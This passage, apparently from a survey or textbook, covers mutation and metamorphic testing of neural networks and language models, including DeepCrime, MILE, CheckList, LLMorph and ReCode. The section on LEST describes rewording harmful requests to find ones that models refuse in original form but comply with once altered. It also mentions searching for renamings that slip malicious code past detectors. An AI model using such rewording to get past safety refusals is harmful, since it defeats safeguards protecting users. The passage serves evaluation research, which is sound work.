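DeepMutation's operators resemble plausible mistakes, but Ma and colleagues stress that they did not intend to simulate human faults. DeepCrime, a 2021 tool by Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, is meant to do so. They derived 35 operators from studies of real faults, which drew on GitHub, the programming forum Stack Overflow and interviews with experts, and implemented 24, all of which act before training. These include removing or mislabelling training data, lowering the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), changing the number of passes through the data, and choosing a different loss function (the quantity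 that training is meant to minimise).

Many of these faults vary in severity. Removing 99% of the training data is easy to detect, but removing 1% may make no difference. DeepCrime looks for the mildest version of each fault that a test set can kill. It first tries removing 99%. If the test set kills that mutant, it runs a binary search, starting at 49.5%, until the remaining range is small enough.

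DeepCrime runs the same search with the training data in place of the test data, assuming that a network reacts most strongly to the examples it learned from. If even the training data cannot kill a mutant, DeepCrime treats it as probably equivalent and leaves it out of the score. Riccio and colleagues give an example in which the training data kill every mutant trained with at least 10% of the data removed, and the test data kill those with at least 25% removed. The score for this operator is then (0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.10) = 0.83. The assumption is open to doubt, because DeepMutation's photograph network reacted more strongly to the test images than to the training images, though some of that reaction may have come from retraining alone.

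Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, checked whether DeepCrime's results are repeatable. They trained 200 unaltered digit-recognition networks and, for each of five amounts of training data removed, 200 altered ones. They then repeatedly drew 20 unaltered and 20 altered networks and applied DeepCrime's test, always with the same test images. The 0% row compares unaltered networks with other unaltered networks.

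| Training data removed | Share of draws in which the test set killed the mutant |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

A threshold of p < 0.05 allows roughly one false alarm in 20, so the 6% rate is unsurprising. The middle rows are a bigger problem, because two testers with the same code, data and test images could easily reach opposite verdicts on a network missing 9% or 12% of its data. DeepCrime's search for the mildest killable fault ends in this region, so the resulting score also depends on chance.

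Tambon and colleagues propose reporting the probability that a mutant is killed instead of a yes or no. They repeat the comparison N times with different draws, count the k kills, and assume at the start that every probability is equally likely. The estimated probability then follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k) distribution. For 47 kills in 100 comparisons, the mean is 48/102, or about 0.47. They repeat the calculation on resampled collections of networks to estimate the error from training only a limited number of them.

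*New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025) points out that under DeepCrime's statistical criterion, adding tests can make a killed mutant survive, which cannot happen with an ordinary test suite. In the earlier example, the effect size d was 1 on 100 images. Suppose the tester adds 100 harder images on which both groups of networks do equally well on average, but with results that vary by 5 images from one network to the next. The average difference is still 2 images, but the spread grows from 2 to about 5.4 (the square root of 2² + 5²) if the two parts vary independently. The effect size falls to 0.37, and the mutant survives. The paper proposes applying Fisher's exact test to each input separately, so that extra inputs cannot undo a kill. Nobody had tried this on real networks when the paper appeared.

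### Extending a test set with surviving mutants

In the library example, the surviving mutant led to a missing test of the fee for ten days. Riccio and colleagues built DeepMetis to search for such missing tests automatically. It starts from a DeepCrime mutant that the test set fails to kill and looks for inputs that the original network handles correctly but the mutant does not.

DeepMetis uses an evolutionary search that keeps a population of inputs, changes them slightly, and favours those that bring the mutant closer to a mistake and differ from the inputs already found. Because training is random, it adds up the results over several trained copies of the mutant. It stores a digit as a set of curves and moves one of the points that define them, so the result still looks handwritten, whereas changing pixels directly can produce unrealistic images. For the second task in the experiments,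 working out where a person is looking from a picture of an eye, DeepMetis adjusts the settings of a program that renders artificial eyes.

The original MNIST test set already killed every mutant, so Riccio and colleagues weakened it by removing every image on which the network was less than fully confident. This left 4,813 images. Adding an average of 19 generated images per mutant raised the average score from 2% to 89%. For the eye pictures, 517 new inputs per mutant raised the score from 29% to 68%. The search worked much better when guided by five copies of each mutant than by one. With a single copy, the score on the eye pictures reached only 40%.

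DLFuzz, an older tool that tries to raise neuron coverage, did almost as well on the digits. It reached 85%, and the difference from DeepMetis was statistically significant for only two of the 12 mutants. But it needed nearly five times as many images, and a person has to check the label of each one.

New inputs might expose only the faults they were made for, so the researchers also tested them on mutants that the search had not used. The extended test sets killed these in 82% of runs. But these mutants also came from DeepCrime, and some of the MNIST mutants were extreme. One that survived the weakened test set had been trained without 90% of its data. The experiment shows that DeepMetis can repair a deliberately weakened test set, which is easier than improving one that already kills nearly every mutant.

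### What counts as the program and what as the test

Panichella and Liem argue that many of the operators for networks blur the line between the program, which the tester should alter, and the tests, which should stay the same. They compare training to test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests first and then revises the program until enough of them pass. Here the training algorithm is the programmer, the network is the program, and the labelled training examples are the tests, so mislabelling some examples alters the tests. Panichella and Liem therefore classify the data operators as a way of extending tests, and accept only model-level operators as clear cases of mutation testing.

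However, they doubt that the model-level operators are realistic. Under the competent programmer hypothesis, real programs are close to correct, so small changes resemble real mistakes. But an automatic procedure, not a programmer, sets a network's weights, and it will never duplicate a layer halfway through training. It is also unclear what a nearly correct network would be. Developers do not want a perfect fit to the training data, because it usually means that the network has memorised the data, and a perfect score on the test data does not guarantee the intended behaviour either.

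The coupling effect, the idea that tests that catch simple faults also catch complex ones, is just as hard to apply. Retraining a network without introducing a fault can change all of it, while adding noise to a few pixels may have no noticeable effect, and no one has established which of the two counts as the small change.

The first objection is much weaker once the tester specifies which tests are being examined. Panichella and Liem describe two sets of tests, the training data and the separate test data used afterwards. DeepMutation and DeepCrime evaluate the separate test data, which they leave unchanged when they mislabel training examples. In this view, the training data and code are the source from which the computer builds the program. A surviving mutant still shows that the test data cannot distinguish a network trained on correct labels from one trained on partly wrong ones. The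 objection applies better to DeepCrime's score, since DeepCrime alters the training data to make mutants and also uses it to determine which mutants count.

### Whether mutants behave like real faults

In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) tested the objection about realism with 86 real faults from four public datasets, each with a repaired version. Nineteen were faults in the data, such as missing values, and the rest were faults in training programs, such as a wrong activation function. The researchers made mutants of each repaired version with DeepCrime, which retrains the network, and DeepMutation++, which does not, and compared them with the original faulty network.

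Each network was represented by five trained or altered copies. An input's killing probability is the share of copies that get it wrong when the matching original gets it right. Two measures compare these probabilities for a mutant, M(t), and a real fault, F(t), over all test inputs t:

Coupling strength = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ M(t)

Overlap = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ max(M(t), F(t))

Suppose three inputs expose the mutant with probabilities 1.0, 0.4 and 0, and the real fault with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. The smaller probabilities for each input add up to 1.0. Coupling strength is 1.0/1.4, or about 0.71, so inputs that expose the mutant mostly expose the fault too. Overlap is lower, at 1.0/2.4 or about 0.42, because the third input exposes only the real fault.

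DeepCrime's mutants had the highest typical coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults, with ties counted in their favour, and the highest typical overlap for 64. Both advantages were statistically significant. The less realistic mutants therefore came from model-level operators, the only kind that Panichella and Liem accept as clear cases of mutation testing.

Their doubts about realism still have some support, because even the retrained mutants did not closely resemble the real faults. DeepCrime's best operators had a typical coupling strength of about 0.6, and typical overlap ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. A test set that kills these mutants has a fair chance of exposing a related real fault, but the mutants leave out much of what real faults do. One likely reason is that each DeepCrime mutant contains a single fault, whereas many of the real cases combined several.

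### Reducing the cost

Retraining makes realistic mutants slow to produce. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on one small digit network in which the analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime. The gap would be far wider for large networks, which can take weeks to train once.

Kim and colleagues tried to improve the fast kind of mutant. Their tool, MuFF, weakens weights gradually instead of flipping or shuffling them, searches for mutants that are hard but possible to kill, and keeps making copies until their average accuracy stabilizes. They judge mutants by sensitivity, the fraction by which the mutation score drops when a weak test set replaces a strong one. If a strong set scores 0.8 and a weak one 0.2, sensitivity is 0.75. MuFF's mutants were on average 25 percentage points more sensitive than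 DeepCrime's, and the tool produced them 61 times faster. Sensitivity measures how well the mutants separate strong test sets from weak ones, not whether they resemble mistakes developers make.

*TensorMutation* aims to make realistic mutants without retraining. Ahmed and colleagues collected 25,252 pairs of original networks and DeepCrime mutants from 71 training programs and set nine of the programs aside for testing. They used pairs from the others to train a second network to predict how a given fault would have changed the weights. A tester makes a mutant by applying the predicted change to a finished network. On 12 real faults, these mutants had the highest typical overlap of all the methods. They were significantly better than DeepMutation++'s mutants, but not significantly better than a control that changed the weights by the same amount in a random direction. With only 12 faults,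 it is unclear whether the predictions capture anything about a fault beyond the size of its effect.

Other researchers save time by running fewer mutants. Lyons and Ghanbari (2025), in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, compared two ways of doing this on eight small image networks:

| Method | Testing time saved | Average error in the mutation score |
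|---|---|---|
| Group similar neurons and alter each group at once | 69.8% | 26.8% too high |
| Group similar mutants and test one from each group | 35.3% | 2.0% too low |

Altering several neurons at once causes more damage, so the test set kills more classes and looks better than it is. The second method's 2.0% error is an average in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Individual scores were much less reliable when the groups were large, which is also when the method saves the most time. Both methods reduce the time needed to test mutants, but neither avoids retraining, the most time-consuming part of DeepCrime.

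### Using mutants to detect adversarial inputs

Mutants can also help to judge a single input while a network is in use. Adversarial inputs are often altered just enough to change the network's answer, so a small change to the network may change it back. *MILE* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2024) describes a 2019 detector by Wang and colleagues that relies on adversarial inputs being more sensitive to such changes than ordinary ones. If slightly altered copies of a network keep giving different answers for an input, the input is suspect. An input that kills many mutants is therefore valuable in a test set but a reason for suspicion here. An ordinary input that is hard to classify could also be flagged.

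### Mutating the examples in a prompt

Retraining a large language model for every mutant would be impractical, so MILE, a method by Wei and colleagues, mutates the prompt instead. Language models can learn a task from a few solved examples placed before the question, which is known as in-context learning. For example, a prompt might contain 20 film reviews, each marked as positive or negative, followed by a new review to classify. Because these examples partly serve the same purpose as an ordinary network's training data, MILE treats the model and its examples together as the program and alters the examples.

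It has six operators, each of which produces 20 mutants, for 120 in total. Three operators change a single example by giving it a wrong label, giving it a meaningless label such as "&", or cutting off the second half of its text. The other three shuffle the examples, replace one with an example from an unrelated translation task, or repeat one.

Under MILE's standard score, a single wrong answer is enough to kill a mutant, a rule that Ma and colleagues had rejected for large test sets. A second score is calculated for each test question, as the share of the six operators that produced at least one mutant that gets it wrong. If only some shuffled prompts and some wrongly labelled ones get a question wrong, that question scores 2/6, or 33%.

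Wei and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter models (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Falcon) on five classification tasks. As in *DeepMutation*, they compared balanced test sets with lopsided ones. Balanced sets averaged 67.6% on the standard score and 32.7% on the second, against 44.2% and 14.3% for lopsided sets. In some cases the balanced sets did not score higher, which Wei and colleagues attribute to models that could not do the task. That explanation fits Falcon, which was close to guessing on two tasks and scored the same with both kinds of set, but it does not fit Vicuna on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna answered 71.2% of those questions correctly, yet the lopsided sets had a slightly higher standard score, 50.4% against 47.5%.

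Shuffling the examples was the most effective operator, leading to a wrong answer on 58.8% of the test questions, compared with 52.4% for wrong labels and 13.2% for shortened texts. But shuffled examples contain the same information, so a reliable model should give the same answer whatever their order. For such a model, every shuffled prompt would be an equivalent mutant, which no test could kill. A high score on this operator therefore mostly measures the model's fragility rather than the quality of the test questions.

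## Rewording tests for language models, from 2020

MILE alters the examples in a prompt to judge a set of test questions. Testers more often use metamorphic testing to judge the model itself, by altering the question or passage and checking how the answer changes. The main difficulty is that rewording a text may change its meaning.

### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method called CheckList for testing text models. The tester lists abilities that a model needs, such as handling names or negation, and writes up to three types of test for each:

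- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple sentences with known labels. A model that rates sentiment should not label "The food is not poor" as negative.
- **Invariance tests** change a detail that should not matter. Replacing "Sharon" with "Erin" in a complaint to an airline should leave its sentiment unchanged.
- **Directional tests** change the text in a way that should move the prediction in only one direction, if at all. Adding "You are extraordinary" to a message should not make its sentiment more negative.

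Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled text, so Ribeiro and colleagues could use real tweets to airlines. They ignored small changes in the sentiment score. A directional test, for example, failed only if the score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1. The table shows failure rates for three commercial services and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on film reviews to classify sentiment.

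| System | Changing a person's name | Adding praise |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2.4% | 12.6% |
| Google | 15.1% | 12.4% |
| Amazon | 9.1% | 1.4% |
| BERT | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The models failed most often on the simplest tests. BERT labelled 92.7% of the film reviews in its benchmark correctly, but failed on 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The commercial services failed on at least 90% of these sentences.

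CheckList also helped the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service, which already tested its model thoroughly. In a five-hour session, the team came up with about 30 tests and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate study, 18 practitioners each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who received the list of abilities and the tools for generating sentences found an average of 6.2 significant bugs, compared with 2.2 for those who worked unaided. The participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study did not measure the value of the two metamorphic types.

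### The catalogue of relations and LLMorph

Researchers went on to write many more relations. Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 different relations covering 24 tasks. Most of these require the answer to stay the same, and the next largest group requires it to change.

They built 36 of the relations into a tool, LLMorph. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o is told that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. It is then asked to name features formed by glaciers, using only this information, or answer "unknown". GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", but when the tool added extra spaces to the text, it answered "cirque". The tool reports a violation because the two answers differ.

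The main experiment ran about 561,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%) and Hermes 2 the highest (21%). The task made a larger difference, with rates of 12% for answering questions about a passage, 17% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 25% for sentiment, and 32% for naming the relation between two people or things. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%:

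| Change to the text | Required effect on the answer | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Add spaces | None | 12% |
| Paraphrase | None | 17% |
| Misspell a word | None | 20% |
| Replace words with their opposites | A different answer | 27% |
| Swap two people or things in a one-way relation, such as parent and child | The opposite relation | 80% |

The datasets included correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could check which errors the relations missed. The model answered the original text wrongly in about 37% of tests, but it violated the relation in only about a quarter of these. In the rest, it usually gave a similarly wrong answer to the altered text. In another 11% of all tests, the model answered the original text correctly but violated the relation. Checking only the answers to the original text would have missed these cases.

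Some violations depended partly on chance. The researchers repeated every violating test nine times, and 62% of these tests failed in at least six of the ten runs. They concluded that randomness was not a major concern, although the other 38% failed in five or fewer. They did not repeat the tests that had passed, some of which might have failed on another run.

About 40% of the violations the team checked by hand were false alarms, ranging from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task. The most common cause was changing the text too much or too little. In one case, the tool misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, and even a person might not recognise the word.

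Other false alarms came from the way LLMorph compares answers. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar the two embeddings are. By default it treats answers as equivalent above a similarity of 0.8 and as different below 0.4. This method sometimes failed to match "unknown" with another way of saying the same thing. It also flagged pairs of different but correct answers, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles II and Charles I. Stricter thresholds would reduce the false alarms but miss more faults, and the chosen thresholds already missed a quarter of the real faults in a trial sample.

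Even a real violation is hard to trace to its cause. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same research group, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a failed test points to a place in the code. A developer can adjust a language model's prompt or filter its output, but the cause may lie in the model's billions of learned numbers.

### Whether the reworded text still means the same

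In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) applied CheckList's ideas to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of the failures they reported show how easily a rewording changes the meaning. GPT-4o answered yes when asked whether Orange County, California, requires airplanes to be quiet, and no when "silent" replaced "quiet". The researchers counted this as an error, but a county can limit noise without requiring silence. They also counted it as an error when GPT-4o rated "I'm really hungry" as neutral and "I'm really starving" as negative, although the second sentence is stronger.

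The most cautious solution allows only changes that are very unlikely to affect the meaning. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of school mathematics problems that differ only in the characters' names or in how numbers are written, such as "$5" and "5 dollars", and discards any pair that becomes ambiguous. This makes a changed answer easy to interpret, but leaves out most of the ways people phrase the same question.

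Studies that allow wider changes usually have people check a sample. For *Brittlebench*, a set of altered benchmarks, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had three experts check the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words, by labeling 35 examples of each on each benchmark. GPT-4o judged 100 examples of every type of change. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information, which meant only that the correct answer stayed the same and nothing needed to find it disappeared. That standard suits exam questions better than sentiment classification, which depends on tone. GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases it judged, so it could have overlooked the same shift in meaning twice.

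Using a similarity score takes less work, because a program can compare the embeddings of the original and reworded texts and reject pairs that are too far apart. However, a high score shows only that two texts are about similar things. They may still require different answers, because changing a single word can reverse the answer.

A second language model can compare the meanings directly. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to check a library of 68 kinds of text change. The model accepted every formatting change, such as doubled spaces, and every switch between equivalent forms, such as "e.g." and "for example". It accepted 74% of word-level changes, such as typos and synonyms. On average, it accepted 67% of all the changes meant to preserve meaning and 15% of a control group of changes meant to alter the content.

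A judge might accept a pair because the texts are almost identical, so Tran also measured edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Embedding similarity would have added less, because it correlated with the judge's judgments (0.57).

The 67% is not a reliable estimate of the share of changes that are valid. The judge often rejected prompts with an added emotional appeal or role, even though the question had not changed. It also accepted some doubtful rewordings, such as one of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". The test used only six original texts.

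Zheng and colleagues warn that relations written by language models can sound plausible but be logically invalid, and suggest checking them against specifications and existing tests before use.

### Model size and stability

Romanou and colleagues found that larger models coped better with rewording in some comparisons but not all. They made four kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks: altering words or spacing, adding characters around the prompt, adding context, and paraphrasing. For each kind, they recorded the largest loss of accuracy. Averaged over the four kinds, the loss was 11.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers) and 5.7 for the 70-billion version. Qwen models lost 4.6 points at 4 billion parameters, 6.6 at 8 billion and 3.6 at 32 billion. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points and GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.1.

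Paraphrases lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, while typos and other word-level changes lowered every model's score by at least 6 points. The paraphrases may have been easy because GPT-4o tends to write in standard language. A single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

The study also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording rather than from some questions being harder than others. If a model answers question i correctly in a share pᵢ of its wordings, then

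Brittleness = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

where p̄ is the average of all the pᵢ. Suppose a model gets one question right in all four wordings and another in two of the four. The top of the fraction is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125, the bottom is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and brittleness is 67%. For some models, wording accounted for up to half of the variation. But each wording ran only once, so ordinary randomness counts as brittleness too. A high score also does not mean that a model is unreliable. One that fails a single wording of a single question, out of 100 questions with four wordings each, scores 75%.

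de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, reached a stronger conclusion, that larger models are often less stable. They gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, with the facts reordered, lengthened, shortened, set in an academic context, set in a business context, and with a contrasting scenario added. The last version does not strictly preserve the meaning and served as a stress test. The paper calls the models agents, but each only had to answer a single prompt.

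The researchers scored each solution by the similarity of its embedding to that of a reference solution. They called a case stable if rewording moved the score by less than 0.05, for example from 0.62 to 0.59. Three model families included two sizes:

| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Stable cases, smaller | Stable cases, larger | Average score change, smaller | Average score change, larger |
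|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30 and 235) | 79.6% | 69.7% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Hermes 4 (70 and 405) | 50.7% | 67.1% | 0.086 | 0.109 |
| gpt-oss (20 and 120) | 27.0% | 64.5% | 0.211 | 0.143 |

The smaller Qwen3 model was the most stable of the seven models, so size did not predict stability in this experiment. Qwen3 was the only family in which the smaller model did better on both measures, and in the gpt-oss family the smaller model did worse on both. De Zarzà and colleagues do not report any of the differences within a family as statistically significant.

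The sample is also small. It has 152 cases (19 problems in eight versions each), and the gap between the two Qwen3 models is about 15 cases. Each model answered each version once, with a setting that makes answers vary between runs, so some of the instability may not come from the wording. A limit of 1,024 tokens per answer could have cut off models that reason at length. The score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text, not whether it is correct, so a correct solution by another method could count as unstable.

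Adding a contrasting scenario was the only change that lowered every model's average score, by 0.09 to 0.45. Academic and business settings made little difference for most models. This suggests that distracting information is a bigger problem than a change of style, although the contrasting scenario is also the change most likely to have altered the meaning.

### Testing a developer's safety claims

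Rewording can also test what developers say about their models. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) introduced LEST, a framework that starts from system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's behaviour and risks. The study applied it to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in three areas: self-harm, violence and other harmful content, and bias.

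1. **Find the claims.** Software picked out 178 statements from the two system cards, and three researchers identified 56 of them as safety claims.
2. **Keep the testable ones.** Prompting the model could provide evidence on 29 claims. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat.
3. **Match claims to prompts.** The researchers selected 97 requests that a model should refuse from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark. At least one request was relevant to 17 of the 29 claims.
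4. **Choose the oracle.** A refusal was the right result to check for 11 claims, nine of which had a matching request. Other claims need a different check. If a developer states that a model occasionally complies with harmful requests, an example of compliance does not contradict the claim.
5. **Reword and compare.** LEST made 1,836 altered versions of the requests and looked for cases in which a model refused the original but complied with the altered version.

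Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. Three automated judges flagged 312 apparent changes from refusal to compliance, but human reviewers confirmed only 19. The confirmed changes came from 11 of the 167 pairs of model and original request that the researchers could test, and they contradicted six of the nine claims.

Many of the other flagged cases were invalid because the rewording had changed the request. In a sample of all the reworded prompts, 89.3% kept the original harmful intent, but only 28.2% of the flagged prompts clearly did. At least 59 of the flagged prompts that had lost the intent had passed a similarity filter. In many of the remaining cases, the judges had wrongly classified a response as compliant.

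The two percentages differ so much because a model should answer a request that rewording has made harmless. Suppose 900 of 1,000 rewordings keep the harmful intent, and the model complies with 1% of those and with half of the 100 that lose it. That gives nine real failures and 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of the apparent failures are real, even though 90% of the rewordings keep the harmful intent. A check on a random sample of rewordings, like the one for *Brittlebench*, therefore does not show that the failures are real.

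Human review has limits too. The three reviewers had an agreement score of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reviewed only cases that the automated judges had flagged, so they would have missed any failure the judges overlooked.

The number of contradicted claims also depends on how broadly one reads them. For one counterexample, Moshood and colleagues tested the system card's statement that Claude Opus 4.8 does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. The statement described results on a particular bias benchmark, but the test request came from a different one. The model should have refused the request and did not, but this contradicts the claim only if the claim applies beyond the original benchmark.

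## Rewriting code and prompts without changing their meaning

When a tester rewords a question in English, people or other models have to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same. This is easier to check with code, because a programmer can often prove that two versions of a function behave identically, or can at least run both on many inputs and compare the results. If the model under test writes code, testers can also use unit tests to grade its answers, however different they look.

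A semantics-preserving transformation is a rewrite that leaves the behaviour of code, or the meaning of text, unchanged. Here is the late-fee function from the library example, followed by a version that combines several such rewrites:

```
def late_fee(days):
    if days > 7:
        return (days - 7) * 2
    return 0
```

```
def late_fee(v0):
    if False:
        v0 = v0 + 1
    if 7 >= v0:
        return 0
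    return (v0 - 7) * 2
```

The second version renames the variable, adds dead code (a block that never runs), and handles the two cases in the opposite order. Both versions compute the same fee for any number of days.

The two versions are not fully equivalent, because the call `late_fee(days=9)` works with the first but crashes with the second, which has no argument named `days`. A tool that makes thousands of rewrites has to rule out such cases automatically. For example, swapping the two sides of `a + b` is safe for whole numbers but changes the result if `a` and `b` are pieces of text, because `+` then joins them in order.

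### Random edits and damaging edits

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers mostly tested models that label or describe code. A typical model reads the body of a function and predicts its name, and rewriting the body without changing what it does should not change the prediction. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies of this kind from 2019 to September 2024, including work by three teams that chose their edits in different ways.

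Rabin and colleagues rewrote programs using fixed rules, such as exchanging one kind of loop for another, and measured how often the model's prediction changed. They applied each rule either in one place or everywhere it fit. Yefet and colleagues instead looked for the most damaging edit. They used the gradient, as DeepXplore does for pixels, to find a new variable name that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Henkel and colleagues combined the two approaches. They drew random sequences of rewrites, left gaps for new names, and used the gradient to fill them.

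Random edits and edits found by search can give very different failure rates for the same model. Suppose a tester has 100 programs and 50 possible new names for a variable in each. In 60 of the programs, exactly one of the 50 names changes the model's prediction. Random renaming then causes a failure in 1.2% of tests on average, but a search that always finds the bad name succeeds on 60% of the programs. The 1.2% rate estimates how often ordinary differences in naming would cause a failure, while the 60% rate matters more if someone is trying to get malicious code past a detector.

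A search does not need access to the model's internals. In one method from the review, the tester replaces each name in turn with a meaningless placeholder and records how much the model's confidence falls. The search then concentrates on the names that the model relies on most. Other methods take a program with a different label, pick out fragments that indicate that label, and insert them as dead code into the program being tested.

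Asgari and colleagues counted 121 different transformations. Most studies used the same few kinds:

| Kind of transformation | Example | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `test_counter` becomes `Bq41wD71` | 86.5% |
| Dead code | Add a block under `if (false)` | 64.5% |
| Control flow | Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | 58% |
| Data | Write 8 as `2 * 4` | 50% |
| Functions | Move an expression into a new function | 24.5% |
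| Library calls | Replace C input and output functions with C++ ones | 6% |

The choice of tasks and models was narrow too. The most common tasks were finding duplicate code and predicting function names, each in 29% of the studies, compared with 9% for completing code and 4.5% for repairing it. CodeBERT, which analyses code but does not write it, was tested in 15 of the 45 studies, more than any other model. Java appeared in 33 studies and JavaScript in only five. The results therefore provide little information about the models that programmers now use to write code, and they are hard to compare because the studies used more than 60 different names for their measures.

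### ReCode

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, tested models that write code. They announce more than 30 transformations and describe 28, in four groups:

| What changes | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring (the description of what the function should do) | 10 | Typos, random capitals, synonyms, past tense, translation into German and back |
| Function name | 6 | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` or `finf_char_long` |
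| Syntax | 6 | `a < b` becomes `b > a`; a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop; new variable names; dead code |
| Format | 6 | Blank lines, tabs instead of spaces, a long line split in two |

The researchers applied them to HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. For the first two groups, the model receives the usual prompt with an altered description or name. The other two groups change code, so the researchers added the first half of a correct solution to the prompt and rewrote that half. The model then has to finish the function.

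Edits to the docstring leave the names of functions, variables and types unchanged. Otherwise, an edit might turn the list `a[][]` into `[a][]`. Wang and colleagues used some transformations that make random edits and others, such as changing the tense, that always give the same result for the same input. They did not search for damaging edits, because such edits are harder to keep natural and finding them takes more computing time.

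To check whether the alterations preserved meaning, five programmers compared each of 150 original prompts with its altered version and scored the pair 0 (meaning totally changed), 0.5 (slightly changed) or 1 (exactly preserved). For 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five gave a 1. The programmers also rated how natural the prompts looked. Altered prompts averaged only 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.92 for the originals, mostly because of typos.

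Some of the rewrites may not keep the original meaning. In one example, the synonym tool changed "which are at least 4 characters long in a string" to "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain". A programmer might guess what this means or might ask for clarification.

### Robust pass@k

ReCode's main score, robust pass@k, counts a problem as solved only if the model succeeds on every altered version of it. For each random transformation, the tool makes s versions of a prompt, and the model makes n attempts at each version. Attempt number i counts as a success only if it passes the tests on all s versions. If rcₛ is the number of such successes for a problem, the score follows the formula for pass@k:

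RPₛ@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − rcₛ, k) / C(n, k)]

In the main experiments, s was 5 and the model made one attempt per version, so the score was the share of problems that the model solved in all versions.

Suppose a model solves eight of ten problems in their original wording, for an ordinary accuracy of 80%. It solves five of these in all five altered versions and fails one version of each of the other three, so its worst-case accuracy is 50%. If it fails every version of the remaining two problems, it succeeds on 37 of the 50 altered prompts, or 74%. A programmer who uses the model once per problem would see a success rate close to 74%.

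Wang and colleagues also report the robust drop, which is the loss as a share of the original score. In this example it is (80 − 50)/80, or 37.5%. A third measure, robust relative, is the share of problems whose answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in at least one altered version. Three of the ten problems change here, so it is 30%. It would rise to 40% if the model also solved an altered version of one of the two problems it originally failed.

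The table shows results for the largest model tested, a 16-billion-parameter version of CodeGen specialised in Python. A problem counted as solved only if the model solved it under every version of every transformation in the group.

| Altered part | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, worst case | MBPP, original | MBPP, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
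| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Format | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to changes in syntax, but nearly all of this effect comes from dead code. On HumanEval, dead code alone lowered the score to 15.9%, the same score as for the syntax changes as a group, while each of the other five syntax changes left it between 47% and 54%. In one failure, the tool inserted a loop that runs zero times, apparently with a return statement inside it, just before the point where the model had to continue the code. The model added only an empty line, as if the function were finished. Few programmers would leave such a loop there, so this result may have little relevance to everyday use.

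CodeGen's average worst-case score improved with model size, from 17.4% at 2 billion parameters to 21.7% at 16 billion. But robust relative also rose, from 27.9% to 35.9%, which Wang and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. It may also have risen because smaller models solve fewer problems, so fewer of their answers can change from right to wrong.

### Why more versions mean lower scores

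Adding a version can lower a worst-case score but never raise it. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each version of a problem, its chance of solving all of five versions is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The docstring group has seven random transformations with five versions each and three fixed ones with one version each, for a total of 38. The model's chance of solving all 38 is 0.9³⁸, or about 2%, even though no wording is harder for it than any other.

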